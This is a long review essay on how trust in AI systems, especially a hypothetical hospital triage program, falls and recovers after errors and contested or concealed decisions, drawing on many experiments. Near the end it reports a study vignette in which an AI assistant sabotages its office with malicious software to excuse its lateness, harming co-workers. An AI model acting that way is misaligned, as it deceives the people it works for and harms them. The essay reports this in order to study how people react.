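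Whether people treat a machine's wrong as a failure of integrity may also depend on how human-like the machine is. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, in *Why people judge humans differently from machines?*, start from the idea that people picture human and machine minds differently, which would lead them to treat a human-like robot more as they treat a human. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that discusses a patient's case and explains its ranking might face more accusations of bad faith than a program that only prints a list.

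### Blaming the people behind the machine

A patient who learns that somebody chose the rule in case B, or changed the setting in case C, can blame that person without deciding whether a program has principles. Kox and colleagues, who trace a robot's apparent intentions to its developers, argue that a system designed to favour one value over another may reduce public trust in its developers and in the organisations that use it. Their argument is about who deserves distrust, and it takes experiments to show whether people actually distrust those developers and organisations.

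The results so far are mixed. In one set of stories about lewd advertisements, Hidalgo and colleagues found that people placed responsibility higher up the chain of command when a machine had done the work. Bigman and colleagues, however, found that people were less likely to hold a company responsible or legally liable when its algorithm discriminated than when an employee did.

Both findings could be true. When a machine takes an employee's place, some of the blame that would have fallen on the employee may pass to a manager, and some may disappear. The company as a whole would then receive less blame, even though its managers would receive a larger share of it. No experiment here measured both, and people may assign blame differently in advertising and hiring.

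People's reactions also depend on what they know about the developers. Bigman and colleagues predicted that people would see more prejudice in a discriminatory algorithm if it came from a software company known for sexist working conditions. They found that people were more outraged when male programmers at such a company had created it. People seem more likely to consider the developers behind an algorithm when they have a reason to suspect them.

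In case C, news of the secret setting supplies that reason. Before then, the hospital may benefit from a belief that machines are impartial. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, studied AI systems that enforce moral rules people have already settled, such as a ban on forced labour among a company's suppliers. In five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans in this role because they thought it had no ulterior motives. A patient may likewise think that a program has nothing to gain from giving her bed to someone else. In case C, whoever configured the program did have something to gain, even though the program itself did not.

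How people react in Case B depends on how the hospital presents the decision. If it publishes the rule about years of life and says who adopted it, people may see the system as applying the rule impartially and take their objections to the hospital's board. If it says only that "the algorithm" decided, they may not know there was a rule to object to. Bigman and colleagues warn that less outrage at algorithms could weaken collective action against discrimination. An organisation that wanted to avoid blame for an unpopular policy would have a reason to let a machine carry it out.

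The organisation may also get less credit for an improvement when a machine makes it. Bigman and colleagues found that a company's reputation gained less when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. Hidalgo and colleagues found that readers gave humans more credit than machines for correcting a biased decision. A hospital that replaced an unfair ranking with a fair one might therefore win back less goodwill than a doctor who gave up an unfair practice.

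Together, the experiments best support a mixture of the three rows. People do judge machines morally, but they often weigh the harm more and the motive less than they would for a human, and they look for a culprit among the people involved when they know enough to suspect one. The mixture probably varies with what they have heard. This matters for measuring trust as well as repairing it, because a survey that asks only about trust in "the system" could miss a collapse of trust in the hospital that runs it.

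### Rules that repeat and rules that can change

Machines differ from people in two further ways that should affect what a single wrong reveals. These experiments did not test this directly, so the argument below rests mostly on reasoning.

A program often applies the same rule to every similar case, whereas a person's decisions vary with tiredness, sympathy and much else. Suppose that a doctor wonders whether the person or program ranking her patients favours the young. She looks only at pairs of patients who are equally ill and equally likely to recover. A nurse or program with no preference would put the younger patient first half the time. A nurse who favoured the young might do so 60% of the time, while a program with that rule would do so every time. (These numbers are invented.)

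If the doctor starts out 10% confident that there is a preference and then sees the younger patient come first in all five pairs, her confidence should rise to about 22% for the nurse and 78% for the program. She can also enter the same patient into the program twice with only the age changed, a test she cannot run on the nurse.

A single decision can therefore reveal more about a program's future conduct than about a person's, even if nobody thinks the program has a character. This would make an objectionable decision more damaging to trust. But a doctor who accepts the rule behind the decision has reason to trust the program more, because she knows it will treat the next patient the same way. The inference is weaker for systems that have learned from data and have no single written rule, and for chatbots that may answer the same question differently on different days.

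People may not reason like this in practice. Bigman and colleagues considered that an algorithm might cause more outrage than a human because it can discriminate against thousands of applicants, while one administrator can discriminate against perhaps hundreds. They found that algorithms caused less outrage, but people who feel little anger at an algorithm's past discrimination may still expect it to discriminate again.

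Developers can also change a program's rule, which should make its past conduct less informative. By contrast, an accountant who has embezzled once brings the same character to her next job. If the hospital in case B replaces the rule and an independent engineer verifies the change, the old rankings are of little use in predicting how the new version will treat an older patient. Without verification, the doctor knows only that the hospital claims to have made a change.

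Zhang's thesis contains the closest evidence. Students trusted the healthcare robot more if they thought the cause of its failure was changeable, and the association was about equally strong for trust based on competence and trust based on integrity. However, it explained less than a tenth of the variation in trust, and it does not show that believing the cause was changeable increased trust. The failures were also technical. Zhang notes that other researchers expect people to see machines as more fixed than humans, which would make people slow to believe that a machine had been corrected, even if engineers could make the correction quickly.

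A verified change also gives people a reason to trust the program, but not whoever was responsible for the original fault. In case C, removing the profit setting gives the doctor a reason to trust the next ranking, but the old setting is still evidence about the integrity of whoever installed it. If that person still has access to the system, they could reinstall it.

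## Errors and deliberate choices: explaining a contested decision

A hospital that refuses a patient an intensive-care bed usually also explains the refusal to the family. How it words that explanation affects which kind of trust the family loses and how they might regain it.

### Excuses, justifications and neutral accounts

Someone who offers an excuse admits that the outcome was bad but denies some or all responsibility for it. In case A, where the system misread a laboratory value, the hospital might say that the system missed how ill the patient was because the laboratory sent the result in the wrong format.

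Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was right. In case B, the hospital might say that it gave the bed to a younger patient because it tries to save as many years of life as it can.

A neutral account describes how the decision was made without defending or disowning it, so a patient's family knows which rule to object to. The hospital might say that one bed was free, that the system ranks patients by expected years of life, and that it estimated six years for this patient and 31 for the other. It could add that this patient would have received the bed under a first-come, first-served rule.

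Justifying a decision is different from describing how it was made, and a hospital may be able to do only one of them. If the system learned from data, the hospital may have good arguments that a particular ranking was fair even though nobody can trace how the system reached it. In other cases, the hospital may be able to describe every step of a calculation that no one would defend.

In case B, the hospital can't use most of the other replies. An excuse would be false, since nothing malfunctioned, and a denial won't work once the family knows who got the bed. The hospital can say it is sorry for the family's loss, but if it apologises for the decision itself, it concedes that the rule was wrong and will look insincere if it keeps using it. To say more than how the ranking worked, it has to justify the rule.

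Explaining the decision carries a risk. Until somebody does, the family can suppose that the harm was an accident. A justification reveals that the hospital foresaw the harm and accepted it, and in case B a neutral account reveals much the same. The family learns that the system works as intended, which should raise its perceived ability, but also that it put something else ahead of their relative, which should lower its perceived benevolence. The effect on perceived integrity should depend on whether they accept the principle behind the decision.

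### One explosion, two explanations

The scouting experiment by Kox and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Each of the 44 students went on two missions, one in a forest and one in a deserted village, with the same kind of partner, either robot or human. A device exploded ahead of them on both missions, but the partner explained the explosion differently each time.

On one mission, the partner said, "I failed to advise you correctly and I know this exposed you to danger," and blamed its equipment, saying, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other mission, it said, "I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving." It again acknowledged the danger but added that "we were losing time." About half the students heard the sensor explanation first, and the rest heard the route explanation first. The researchers also varied the order of the settings.

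| Average rating, scale of 1 to 5 | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability: quickest route | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence: weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence: quickest route | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity: weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity: quickest route | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

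Just after the explosion, before the partner had explained it, the students gave almost the same ratings on both missions. The same thing had happened to them each time, so the gap that opened afterwards probably comes from the explanations. When the partner blamed its sensor, perceived benevolence returned to its starting level and perceived integrity nearly did. When the partner said it had chosen the fast route, perceived integrity stayed low and perceived benevolence fell another half point.

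That further fall is the most informative result because time alone is unlikely to explain it, whereas some of the recovery after the sensor explanation might have happened anyway.

The pattern was the same for robots and humans. Students also liked the partner less when it had chosen the risk. They were somewhat less willing to take it on another mission (about 2.5 versus 3.0), though this difference was not statistically significant. A group of 44 is too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

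The partner's perceived ability rose by roughly half a point after either explanation. Kox and colleagues had expected little gain when the partner admitted that its sensor was weak. They suggest that students may have seen the partner and its sensor as separate. One student said that the human partner had "trusted his device", and another said much the same of the robot.

They also suggest that "I failed to advise you correctly" may have worked as an apology. If so, the partners' explanations differed by more than error versus deliberate choice, because only one partner admitted a failure, which it then excused. Some of the sensor explanation's success may come from its apologetic tone.

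The partner's defence of its choice was also weak, because it gave a reason for hurrying but didn't argue that the time saved was worth the danger. But the students had orders to search the area as thoroughly and quickly as possible, so speed was one of their own goals. The partner's appeal to speed still didn't restore their belief in its benevolence or integrity.

The harm was mild, since the students were sitting at a computer and the explosion hurt nobody. A patient's family might react much more strongly to a deliberate choice. Kox and colleagues point out that soldiers might react less strongly than students, because their training may teach them to put the mission ahead of their own safety.

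The low integrity ratings are also hard to interpret. The partner revealed its priorities only after the explosion, and Kox and colleagues think the students may have taken its earlier silence as dishonest. The students may therefore have objected to the priorities themselves, to the partner's silence about them, or to both.

### When a reason for a choice restores trust

Explanations can be very effective at restoring trust after ordinary errors. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of investment advice from an AI system. An explanation after a mistake helped trust recover, and there was some evidence that trust rose above its starting level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

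An explanation can also restore trust after a deliberate choice, as it did for the firefighting robot in the experiment by Webb and colleagues. But that robot had a stronger moral reason, because it left its teammate to rescue a person. The scouting robot exposed its teammate to a bomb to save time.

The firefighting robot also required less of the player, who only had to wait 30 seconds. It said that it "can't" come, which implied that it had no real alternative and made its justification somewhat more like an excuse.

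The timing of the measurements may also matter. The benefit of the firefighting robot's explanation appeared only as the game went on, and Webb and colleagues suggest that players felt the rejection before they weighed the reason for it. Kox and colleagues took their last rating before the students knew whether the partner's next instruction was sound. If the students had continued for another 20 minutes without an explosion, they might have come to think better of a partner that put speed first.

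Webb and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Bai and Chen compared several explanations for a robot's departure from a person's instructions in a navigation task. The robot regained the most trust when it blamed outside circumstances and the least when it blamed a failure of integrity.

Together with the results from the scouting missions, this gives an organisation a reason to pass off a choice as an accident. A hospital that blamed case B on a data error would probably be forgiven sooner, at least until somebody found the rule. It would then be in the position of the tax accountant who falsely denied her ignorance and ended up looking as dishonest as a cheat. (Whether a system's account of its own behaviour is true is a separate problem.)

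### Whether the listener shares the principle

Almost everyone would accept that a robot should rescue a bystander before helping a teammate put out a fire. The rule in case B lacks that broad support, so the same justification will sound reasonable to one relative and outrageous to another.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, measured how closely people's trust in an adviser follows their moral agreement with it. In their first experiment, 1,008 people in Britain read two dilemmas about killing one person to save several, and said what they thought was right. They then read an adviser's recommendation on each dilemma and rated how trustworthy that adviser was. Both advisers were human for some participants and AI for others.

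One adviser was utilitarian, meaning it favoured whatever did the most good overall, and said that "killing the one person would bring about better consequences overall". The other said that "killing people is just wrong" and that the duty not to kill holds even when killing would have good consequences.

In some dilemmas, the death was the means of saving the others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group hiding in a cellar. People were divided about these, with 42% in favour of the killing and 46% against, and they trusted the utilitarian adviser less. In others, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a hospital room with several people in it to a room with one. Here 70% were in favour, and people trusted the utilitarian adviser more.

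Individuals also trusted the adviser more when they agreed with its advice. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, agreement accounts for 17% to 24% of the variation in trust that other factors leave unexplained, while whether the advice was utilitarian or rule-based accounts for only 2% to 4%. This smaller effect favoured the adviser who refused to kill, even in the dilemmas where most people would have made the sacrifice.

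A second experiment, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas in which nobody had to die. In one, a woman chose between a week of building houses for a charity and a week with her lonely, housebound mother. People again trusted the utilitarian adviser less, but whether they agreed with the adviser explained the whole difference. In the dilemmas about killing, some distrust of the utilitarian remained after Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, and it was stronger towards human advisers than towards AI.

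Ranking patients for intensive care is more like redirecting the gas than smothering the baby, because the hospital gives the younger patient a bed that both patients need and doesn't use the older patient's death to save the younger one. These results suggest that many people would accept the principle and trust a system that applied it. But the participants were judging how many lives to save, not whose life had more years left, and none of them had a relative whose life was at stake.

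Myers and Everett measured trust only after the recommendation, and every adviser gave a reason. Their results therefore show whom people trust when they disagree, but not how much trust a reason restores.

In the second experiment, people expected utilitarian advice more from an AI than from a human. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) had already found, in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, that people think algorithms are more likely than humans to maximise some measured outcome. People objected to deciding moral trade-offs this way, and Dietvorst and Bartels argue that this is why they disapprove of algorithms making such decisions.

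If they are right, a hospital that defends its system by saying it saves the most years of life may confirm what people dislike about it. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, uses the ranking of patients as an example and advises organisations to consider giving a human the final say, partly because the decision will then feel more acceptable. However, if a doctor approves every ranking, the same patients get beds as before, even though the decision feels different.

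Another recent experiment found a less negative response to utilitarian machines. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao of 447 people in China. Each participant chatted with a warm or a businesslike chatbot for about six minutes, and the chatbot then gave its view on a moral dilemma. When it accepted harm to one person to save more people, participants credited it with slightly more moral feeling than when it refused. Zhang suggests that they heard concern for the people it would save rather than cold calculation.

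When nobody's life was at risk, people tended to find a warm chatbot more trustworthy than a businesslike one. In life-and-death cases, they attributed more moral agency and feeling to the businesslike one, especially when it recommended the sacrifice. A hospital might therefore do better to explain soberly why a patient was refused a bed than to have its system express sympathy. But the study involved a single short chat with no real consequences, and most participants were young, urban and well educated.

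Agreeing with a decision also seems to build less trust in a machine than in a person. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethics, describes participants who doubted a robot adviser even when its advice matched their own thinking. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Myers and Everett measured a similar effect. People who agreed with an AI's advice were less confident that they would agree with it next time than people who had agreed with a human adviser.

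Despite this distrust, people still value the advice itself. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 187 people, including scholars and clergy, compared answers from the AI model GPT-4 with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. They found the two about equally useful, and when they had to choose, 57% preferred the AI's.

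### Whether an explanation changes anyone's mind

A justification could win over people who thought the decision was wrong, or it could merely reassure those who already thought it was right. An average cannot show which has happened. Suppose that 60 out of 100 relatives accept the rule about years of life and 40 reject it. If the hospital's justification raises trust by one point among the 60 and lowers it by one point among the 40, average trust rises by 0.2 points. The hospital might call that a successful repair, although it has driven 40 families further away. If only 30 had accepted the rule, the same words with the same effects would have lowered the average by 0.4. (These numbers are invented.)

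Different mixtures of opinion could therefore help explain why a justification seems to work in one experiment and fail in another. In the scouting missions, if some students had accepted the case for speed while others were appalled by it, their ratings of the partner's benevolence should have spread out after the partner explained its choice. But the standard deviation hardly changed, going from 0.9 to 1.0. Most students probably moved in the same direction, though a mild split could have gone unnoticed.

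The best evidence on persuasion comes from advice that people received before a decision. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked 663 people in Britain about everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. People marked their view on a 100-point scale from selfish to unselfish. They then chatted with an AI adviser, which recommended the selfish option, and answered again.

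The adviser gave some people sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. It gave others only a recommendation, padded with a restatement of the dilemma. A third group got absurd reasons, including a warning that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated.

The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. With sensible reasons added, the shift was about 10 points, judging by the published averages. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Absurd reasons pushed people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with a recommendation if it seems good enough, without being persuaded by the argument. They note that Krügel and colleagues (2026) independently found that adding a short justification made no difference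 to how people judged a life-and-death dilemma.

The average first answer in the laptop experiment was well on the unselfish side, so most people probably disagreed with the AI adviser at first. The adviser therefore did move opponents a little, but mostly by taking a side. After people heard sensible reasons or none, the average answer still favoured the unselfish option.

The adviser's reasons affected people's opinions of it differently from their opinions about the dilemma. People rated the adviser most trustworthy when it gave sensible reasons, less so when it gave none, and least when its reasons were absurd. A hospital's justification might likewise make its system seem more trustworthy without persuading anyone to agree with its rule. Families might think better of a hospital that had clearly thought about the problem, even if they would have decided differently.

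This is a guess, because advice about a laptop is very different from a defence of harm already done, and a grieving family has far more reason to look for flaws in an argument. To test it, researchers would need to record people's moral views, have a system make a decision that leaves them worse off, and then compare a justification with a neutral account and with silence, separately for supporters and opponents. None of these experiments did that, so whether a justification regains the trust of people who reject the principle remains untested.

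### What to say, and when to say it

An explanation that people would accept from a human can fail when it comes from a machine. Vonasch and colleagues studied offers that seem too generous, in this case a cookie plus $2, which tend to make people suspect a catch. When a robot explained the offer by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends, people found the explanation implausible, suspected more hidden drawbacks, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. A ranking program that claimed to have agonised over a patient might meet the same suspicion.

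*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) reports an experiment in which a robot explained why it had or hadn't done something, such as leaving a shop with everything it was holding. The kind of explanation it gave affected how far people trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. However, the difference in trust between the researchers' own version of the explanation and one of the alternatives was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

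Organisations can also explain their priorities before anything goes wrong. In an earlier study by Kox's group, people trusted a partner more when it stated how certain it was, for example that it detected danger "with 80% certainty", and they lost less trust when its advice proved wrong. Kox and colleagues expect disclosing priorities in advance to have the same effect, but they have not yet tested this.

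For the hospital, that would mean publishing the rule about years of life before the first patient loses a bed under it. Some people would distrust the system from the start, and publishing the rule would not make an older patient's family think it fair. But the family could not say that the hospital had hidden the rule, and anyone who objected could challenge it while there was still time to change it.

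## How far trust falls, how widely the damage spreads and whether time restores it

After a hospital explains a contested ranking by its AI system, the doctors who saw that decision continue to see the system rank patients. Over the following weeks, their trust may recover, stay low or turn into distrust of other AI systems. Few experiments follow people long enough to show which happens, and they measure recovery in different ways.

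### What counts as recovery or collapse

A failure can have several outcomes:

- **Full return:** trust gets back to its level before the failure.
- **Partial return:** trust rises from its lowest point but stops short of that level.
- **Use without trust:** people keep relying on the system although their trust has stayed low.
- **Abandonment:** people who have a choice stop relying on it.

Trust has collapsed if it stays near its lowest point, or falls further, after people have had a fair chance to see the system behave well. It can collapse even while people keep using the system.

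A simple measure of the return is the share of the loss that people regain:

share regained = (later trust − lowest trust) / (trust before the failure − lowest trust)

In Webb and colleagues' study of a firefighting robot, the figure was 98% among players who heard an explanation and about half among those who did not.

How fully trust recovers depends on the baseline. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, trust in a construction robot peaked at 76.5 out of 100 after a successful delivery, then fell, and the robot regained 44% of the lost trust after it apologized. But people who had only read about the robot had rated their trust at 65.3, almost exactly the level after the apology, so by that baseline trust had fully returned.

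One event can also affect each outcome differently. After an explosion in the experiment by Kox and colleagues, the scouting partner said it had chosen the quickest route. Students then regained about a fifth of their lost belief in its ability but kept losing belief in its benevolence. They all kept walking behind it because they had been ordered to.

Restoring trust fully is not always the right goal. Webb and colleagues suggest that an emergency team may need only enough trust to keep working together, and that aiming for that level may avoid the risks of trusting too much. If a failure revealed a real fault that nobody has fixed, trust that returned to its old level would be badly calibrated.

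### Repeated failures

Trust tends to fall faster than it rises. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Alhaji and colleagues in which people's trust in a robot grew gradually while it worked well and dropped more sharply after each mistake. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, describes the same pattern.

How far trust falls may depend little on which ethical principle an AI violates. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, people read about an AI teammate whose recommendations violated or respected various ethical principles. Violations lowered their trust. The particular principle violated affected how unethical they thought the AI was, but not how much they trusted it.

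People's expectations of a system may matter more. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as parents to a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, so they might still trust it after an unethical act. Once they thought it had matured, they would probably lose trust in it after the same act. The pilots were predicting their own reactions, and such predictions can be wrong. If they were right, doctors might be tolerant of a system that ranks patients during its trial period, though the patients would have less reason to be.

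*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) tracked trust in an AI teammate over three missions. Each team had two humans and an AI secretly played by a person working for the researchers. The AI acted ethically or unethically in each mission, and participants reported their trust after each one. Unethical acts affected nearly every measure of trust. By the third mission, trust in the AI had returned to its first-mission level.

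This is weak evidence that trust recovers from a moral wrong, because Schelble and colleagues' summary does not separate the ethical AI from the unethical one. Even if trust in the unethical AI did return to its first rating, participants gave that rating after the AI's first unethical act, when trust was probably already damaged. Good conduct is also unlikely to explain the return if the AI went on acting unethically. People may have got used to its behaviour.

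Researchers have studied repeated malfunctions more closely. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people processed boxes with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked the wrong box three times and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. By the end, none of these had fully restored people's belief in its ability or integrity, but all except denial had restored their belief in its benevolence.

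*Robot* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023), a news release about the experiment, quotes Robert as saying that the results support the adage in the title. But the experiment measured trustworthiness only once, a limitation that Esterwood later acknowledged, so it can't show that repairs become less effective as failures accumulate. The repairs might have been just as incomplete after a single mistake.

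*Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), a companion experiment, measured trust after each of three failures. The robot's replies made a significant difference only after the second failure. If repairs simply wore out, they should have worked best after the first. Picking the wrong box is also a competence failure, so neither experiment shows how many moral wrongs people will tolerate.

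### Good conduct after a lie

The clearest test of whether good conduct restores trust used a human partner. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) had 262 people play seven rounds of a game with a partner they never met. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Money that was passed tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. Passing was the main measure of trust, since a participant who passed could lose the whole $6.

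The partner did not exist, and the researchers had fixed his moves in advance. He returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. After each round, participants learned what he had returned, or would have returned if they had passed him money.

Half the participants also received a lie before each of the first two rounds, in a handwritten note saying that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some participants received a promise that he would return $9 every time from then on. Others received an apology, both messages or no message.

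This design separates selfishness from dishonesty. A partner who keeps all $18 is selfish, but he has deceived nobody unless he first promised to return $12.

The table shows how often participants passed in rounds three to six, how often the researchers' statistical model projects that they would pass in the long run, and how they rated the partner at the end. (The percentages are calculated from the average earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues published.)

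| Earlier lies? | Message before round three | Passed, rounds 3–6 | Projected long-run rate | Final trust rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 57% | 89% | 3.48 |
| No | Promise | 86% | 90% | 4.77 |
| No | Apology | 62% | 92% | 3.99 |
| No | Both | 79% | 86% | 4.85 |
| Yes | None | 36% | 52% | 2.21 |
| Yes | Promise | 47% | 60% | 2.65 |
| Yes | Apology | 39% | 58% | 2.31 |
| Yes | Both | 50% | 73% | 2.64 |

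When the partner had been selfish but had not lied, good conduct was enough to restore trust, though a promise restored it sooner. In round three, before the partner had returned anything, a promise raised the chance of passing by 58 percentage points. By round six that advantage had shrunk to 7 points, as participants who had received no message caught up. The apology alone made no reliable difference.

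At the end, participants who had received a promise still thought better of the partner than those who had not, although by then they were passing only slightly more often. Perhaps they gave him credit for keeping his word.

Lies did more lasting damage. Among participants who received no message before round three, those whose partner had lied to them were 36 percentage points less likely to pass in round six than those whose partner had not, although both groups had seen the same returns. After the lies, a promise raised the passing rate in round three by only about 7 points, presumably because few people believed it.

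Averaged over the different messages, lying would have earned the partner about $7 more in the first two rounds but cost him about $10 over the next four.

Schweitzer and colleagues' conclusion that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers is too strong. When participants made their choice in round six, they had seen only three fair returns. In the worked example about the accountant, the manager needed 15 honest acts to regain her confidence after one dishonest act, so three are too few to tell a slow recovery from a permanent loss. The long-run figures are projections from the same few rounds.

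Even the trust that came back was partly conditional. Participants passed less often in the seventh round, after the researchers announced that it would be the last. They seem to have trusted the partner partly because he had a reason to keep their trust for future rounds. A hospital that behaves well while journalists are watching may win back the same conditional trust.

The difference between selfishness and lying matters for case B, in which the system ranks patients by expected years of life. If the hospital has said nothing misleading about the rule, a family that objects to it is in roughly the same position as the participants with the selfish partner. If the hospital had assured patients that age would not count against them, the family would also have been deceived, and good conduct afterwards would probably restore less trust.

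When a decision is contested, people may disagree about what good conduct is. The game avoided this problem because most participants presumably saw half of the $18 as a fair return. In case B, the system will also rank the next patient by expected years of life. Doctors who accept that rule will see another sound decision and could regain trust over time, while those who reject it will see another injustice and could lose more. This remains a prediction, because none of these experiments followed people who disagreed about a rule through a series of decisions.

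### When people stop using a system

Schweitzer and colleagues point out that trust could recover more easily in their game than it often can elsewhere, because participants saw the partner's good behaviour even when they refused to pass. A patient who moves to another hospital won't see whether the first one's rankings improve. Esterwood similarly says in the Michigan news release that a robot may be able to do better after a mistake but never get the chance. People who stop using a system can therefore go on distrusting it after the reason for their distrust has gone.

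People may abandon a machine sooner than they would a person. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs better than a human. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) summarises these and later findings. People had no preference between a human and an algorithmic adviser when they knew nothing about how well either performed. After seeing the adviser make a mistake, they reduced their reliance on the algorithm more than on the human.

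Later work narrowed this result. Longoni and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Berger and others in which the extra loss of reliance did not appear if the algorithm could learn. They also cite research in which people preferred algorithms to humans for some tasks, such as numerical estimates. A visible error need not end trust in a system, especially if people expect it to improve or if an explanation follows, as in Han and Ko's experiment on financial advice.

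But these were mostly errors of skill, and an ability to learn is less reassuring after a contested decision. If a family objects to ranking patients by expected years of life, more accurate estimates of those years don't address the objection.

People may feel less anger at an algorithm than at a human and still be quicker to stop using it. The evidence on algorithm aversion can therefore be consistent with the finding that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does, though the two also seem to conflict. Longoni and colleagues treat them as separate lines of research, one about reliance and the other about moral judgement. A hospital could receive few complaints about its system while its doctors become less willing to follow it.

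People often can't abandon the system without giving up something they need. Longoni and colleagues note that citizens usually cannot choose whether a person or an algorithm decides on their unemployment benefits, but can choose whether to apply. Their studies suggest that hearing about one failed system can make people less inclined to use public services. Someone who doesn't apply for benefits because of this distrust loses money she may be entitled to, and the agency that caused the distrust pays out less.

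At work, where an employer may require people to use a system, performance is a poor guide to trust. In the three missions Schelble and colleagues studied, participants' trust in their teammates was not significantly related to how well they performed, so a manager who looked only at results could have missed a loss of trust. Robert warns in the Michigan news release that workers may find ways around a robot they distrust, which could hurt their performance and even lead to them losing their jobs.

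Surveys can show such a gap between use and trust if the same people answer questions about both. They are much less useful for showing whether trust has recovered. Suppose that 40% of the public trusts medical AI before a scandal and 40% trusts it a year later. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps half of those who trusted it stopped and an equal number of other people started. Researchers would have to question the same people both times to tell the difference.

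A survey that covers only current users can mislead even more. In an invented example, 100 people use a system, and after a scandal 60 of them rate their trust at 7 out of 10 and 40 rate it at 2, for an average of 5. If 30 of the distrustful users then leave, the average among those who remain rises to about 6.3. The company could report a recovery even though nobody has regained any trust.

### From one system to others

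People often generalise from one bad experience to a whole group. *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* (McCombs School of Business) describes research in which people who had dealt with an untrustworthy partner were less likely to trust someone else later. A bad experience increased distrust about twice as much as a good one increased trust. If one rideshare driver treats a passenger badly, the passenger may expect the same from other drivers.

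*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether a moral wrong by one AI has this effect. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its co-workers got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Readers then rated how likely the assistant was to behave immorally in other ways, such as doing something illegal, and how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do so.

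In the second experiment, 684 people were given nearly the same story about an assistant called Ezal, described as either an AI or a human. This time the ratings covered all AIs and all humans.

| Assistant in the story | Rating of that assistant: ordinary act → sabotage | Rating of the wider group: ordinary act → sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2.63 → 4.53 | Chatbot assistants: 2.74 → 3.93 |
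| Human | 2.67 → 5.30 | Human assistants: 2.67 → 3.49 |
| AI called Ezal | 2.38 → 5.17 | AIs in general: 2.51 → 3.61 |
| Human called Ezal | 2.70 → 5.58 | Humans in general: 4.05 → 4.15 |

(On this scale of 1 to 7, a higher number means that readers thought immoral behaviour more likely.)

Sabotage by one chatbot damaged the reputation of chatbot assistants about as much as sabotage by one human damaged that of human assistants. The effect was slightly larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sabotage by a single AI also made readers think worse of AIs in general, whereas sabotage by a single human barely changed their view of humanity.

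Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it applies only to how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people rated AIs in general as less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than readers of the human version rated humans in general (4.15). Most people have known many humans, good and bad, so one more example changes their opinion of humans little. Manoli and colleagues suspect that people have too little experience of AIs to have stable views of them. If so, this kind of spillover should weaken as people get to know more systems.

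Both experiments measured moral judgements, not trust, and did so a few minutes after people had read a short story, so they cannot show how long the effect lasts. The assistant's behaviour was also plainly wrong, which makes it more like case C, the secret profit setting, than case B.

Longoni and colleagues found a similar pattern with government failures. In 13 studies with 3,724 people, they tested reactions to errors and biases in systems used for tasks such as allocating benefits and looking for fraud. People who learned of an algorithm's failure were more inclined to expect another algorithm to fail than people who learned of a human's failure were to expect another human to fail.

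Longoni and colleagues trace this to the belief that algorithms are all much alike. People tend to see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various agents, and gave algorithms an average of 1.86 out of 7 and other humans 5.34. But Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies hire different companies or build their own systems, so one agency's system may have little in common with another's.

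Some spread of distrust is reasonable, however. If two hospitals bought the same program from the same supplier, finding a secret profit setting in one hospital's copy is a good reason to inspect the other's. The failure of an unrelated system is a much weaker reason, and a patient who refuses a reliable program because of it has let her trust fall too far. A hospital could try to limit the damage by explaining who built its system and how it differs from the one that failed, if the differences are real.

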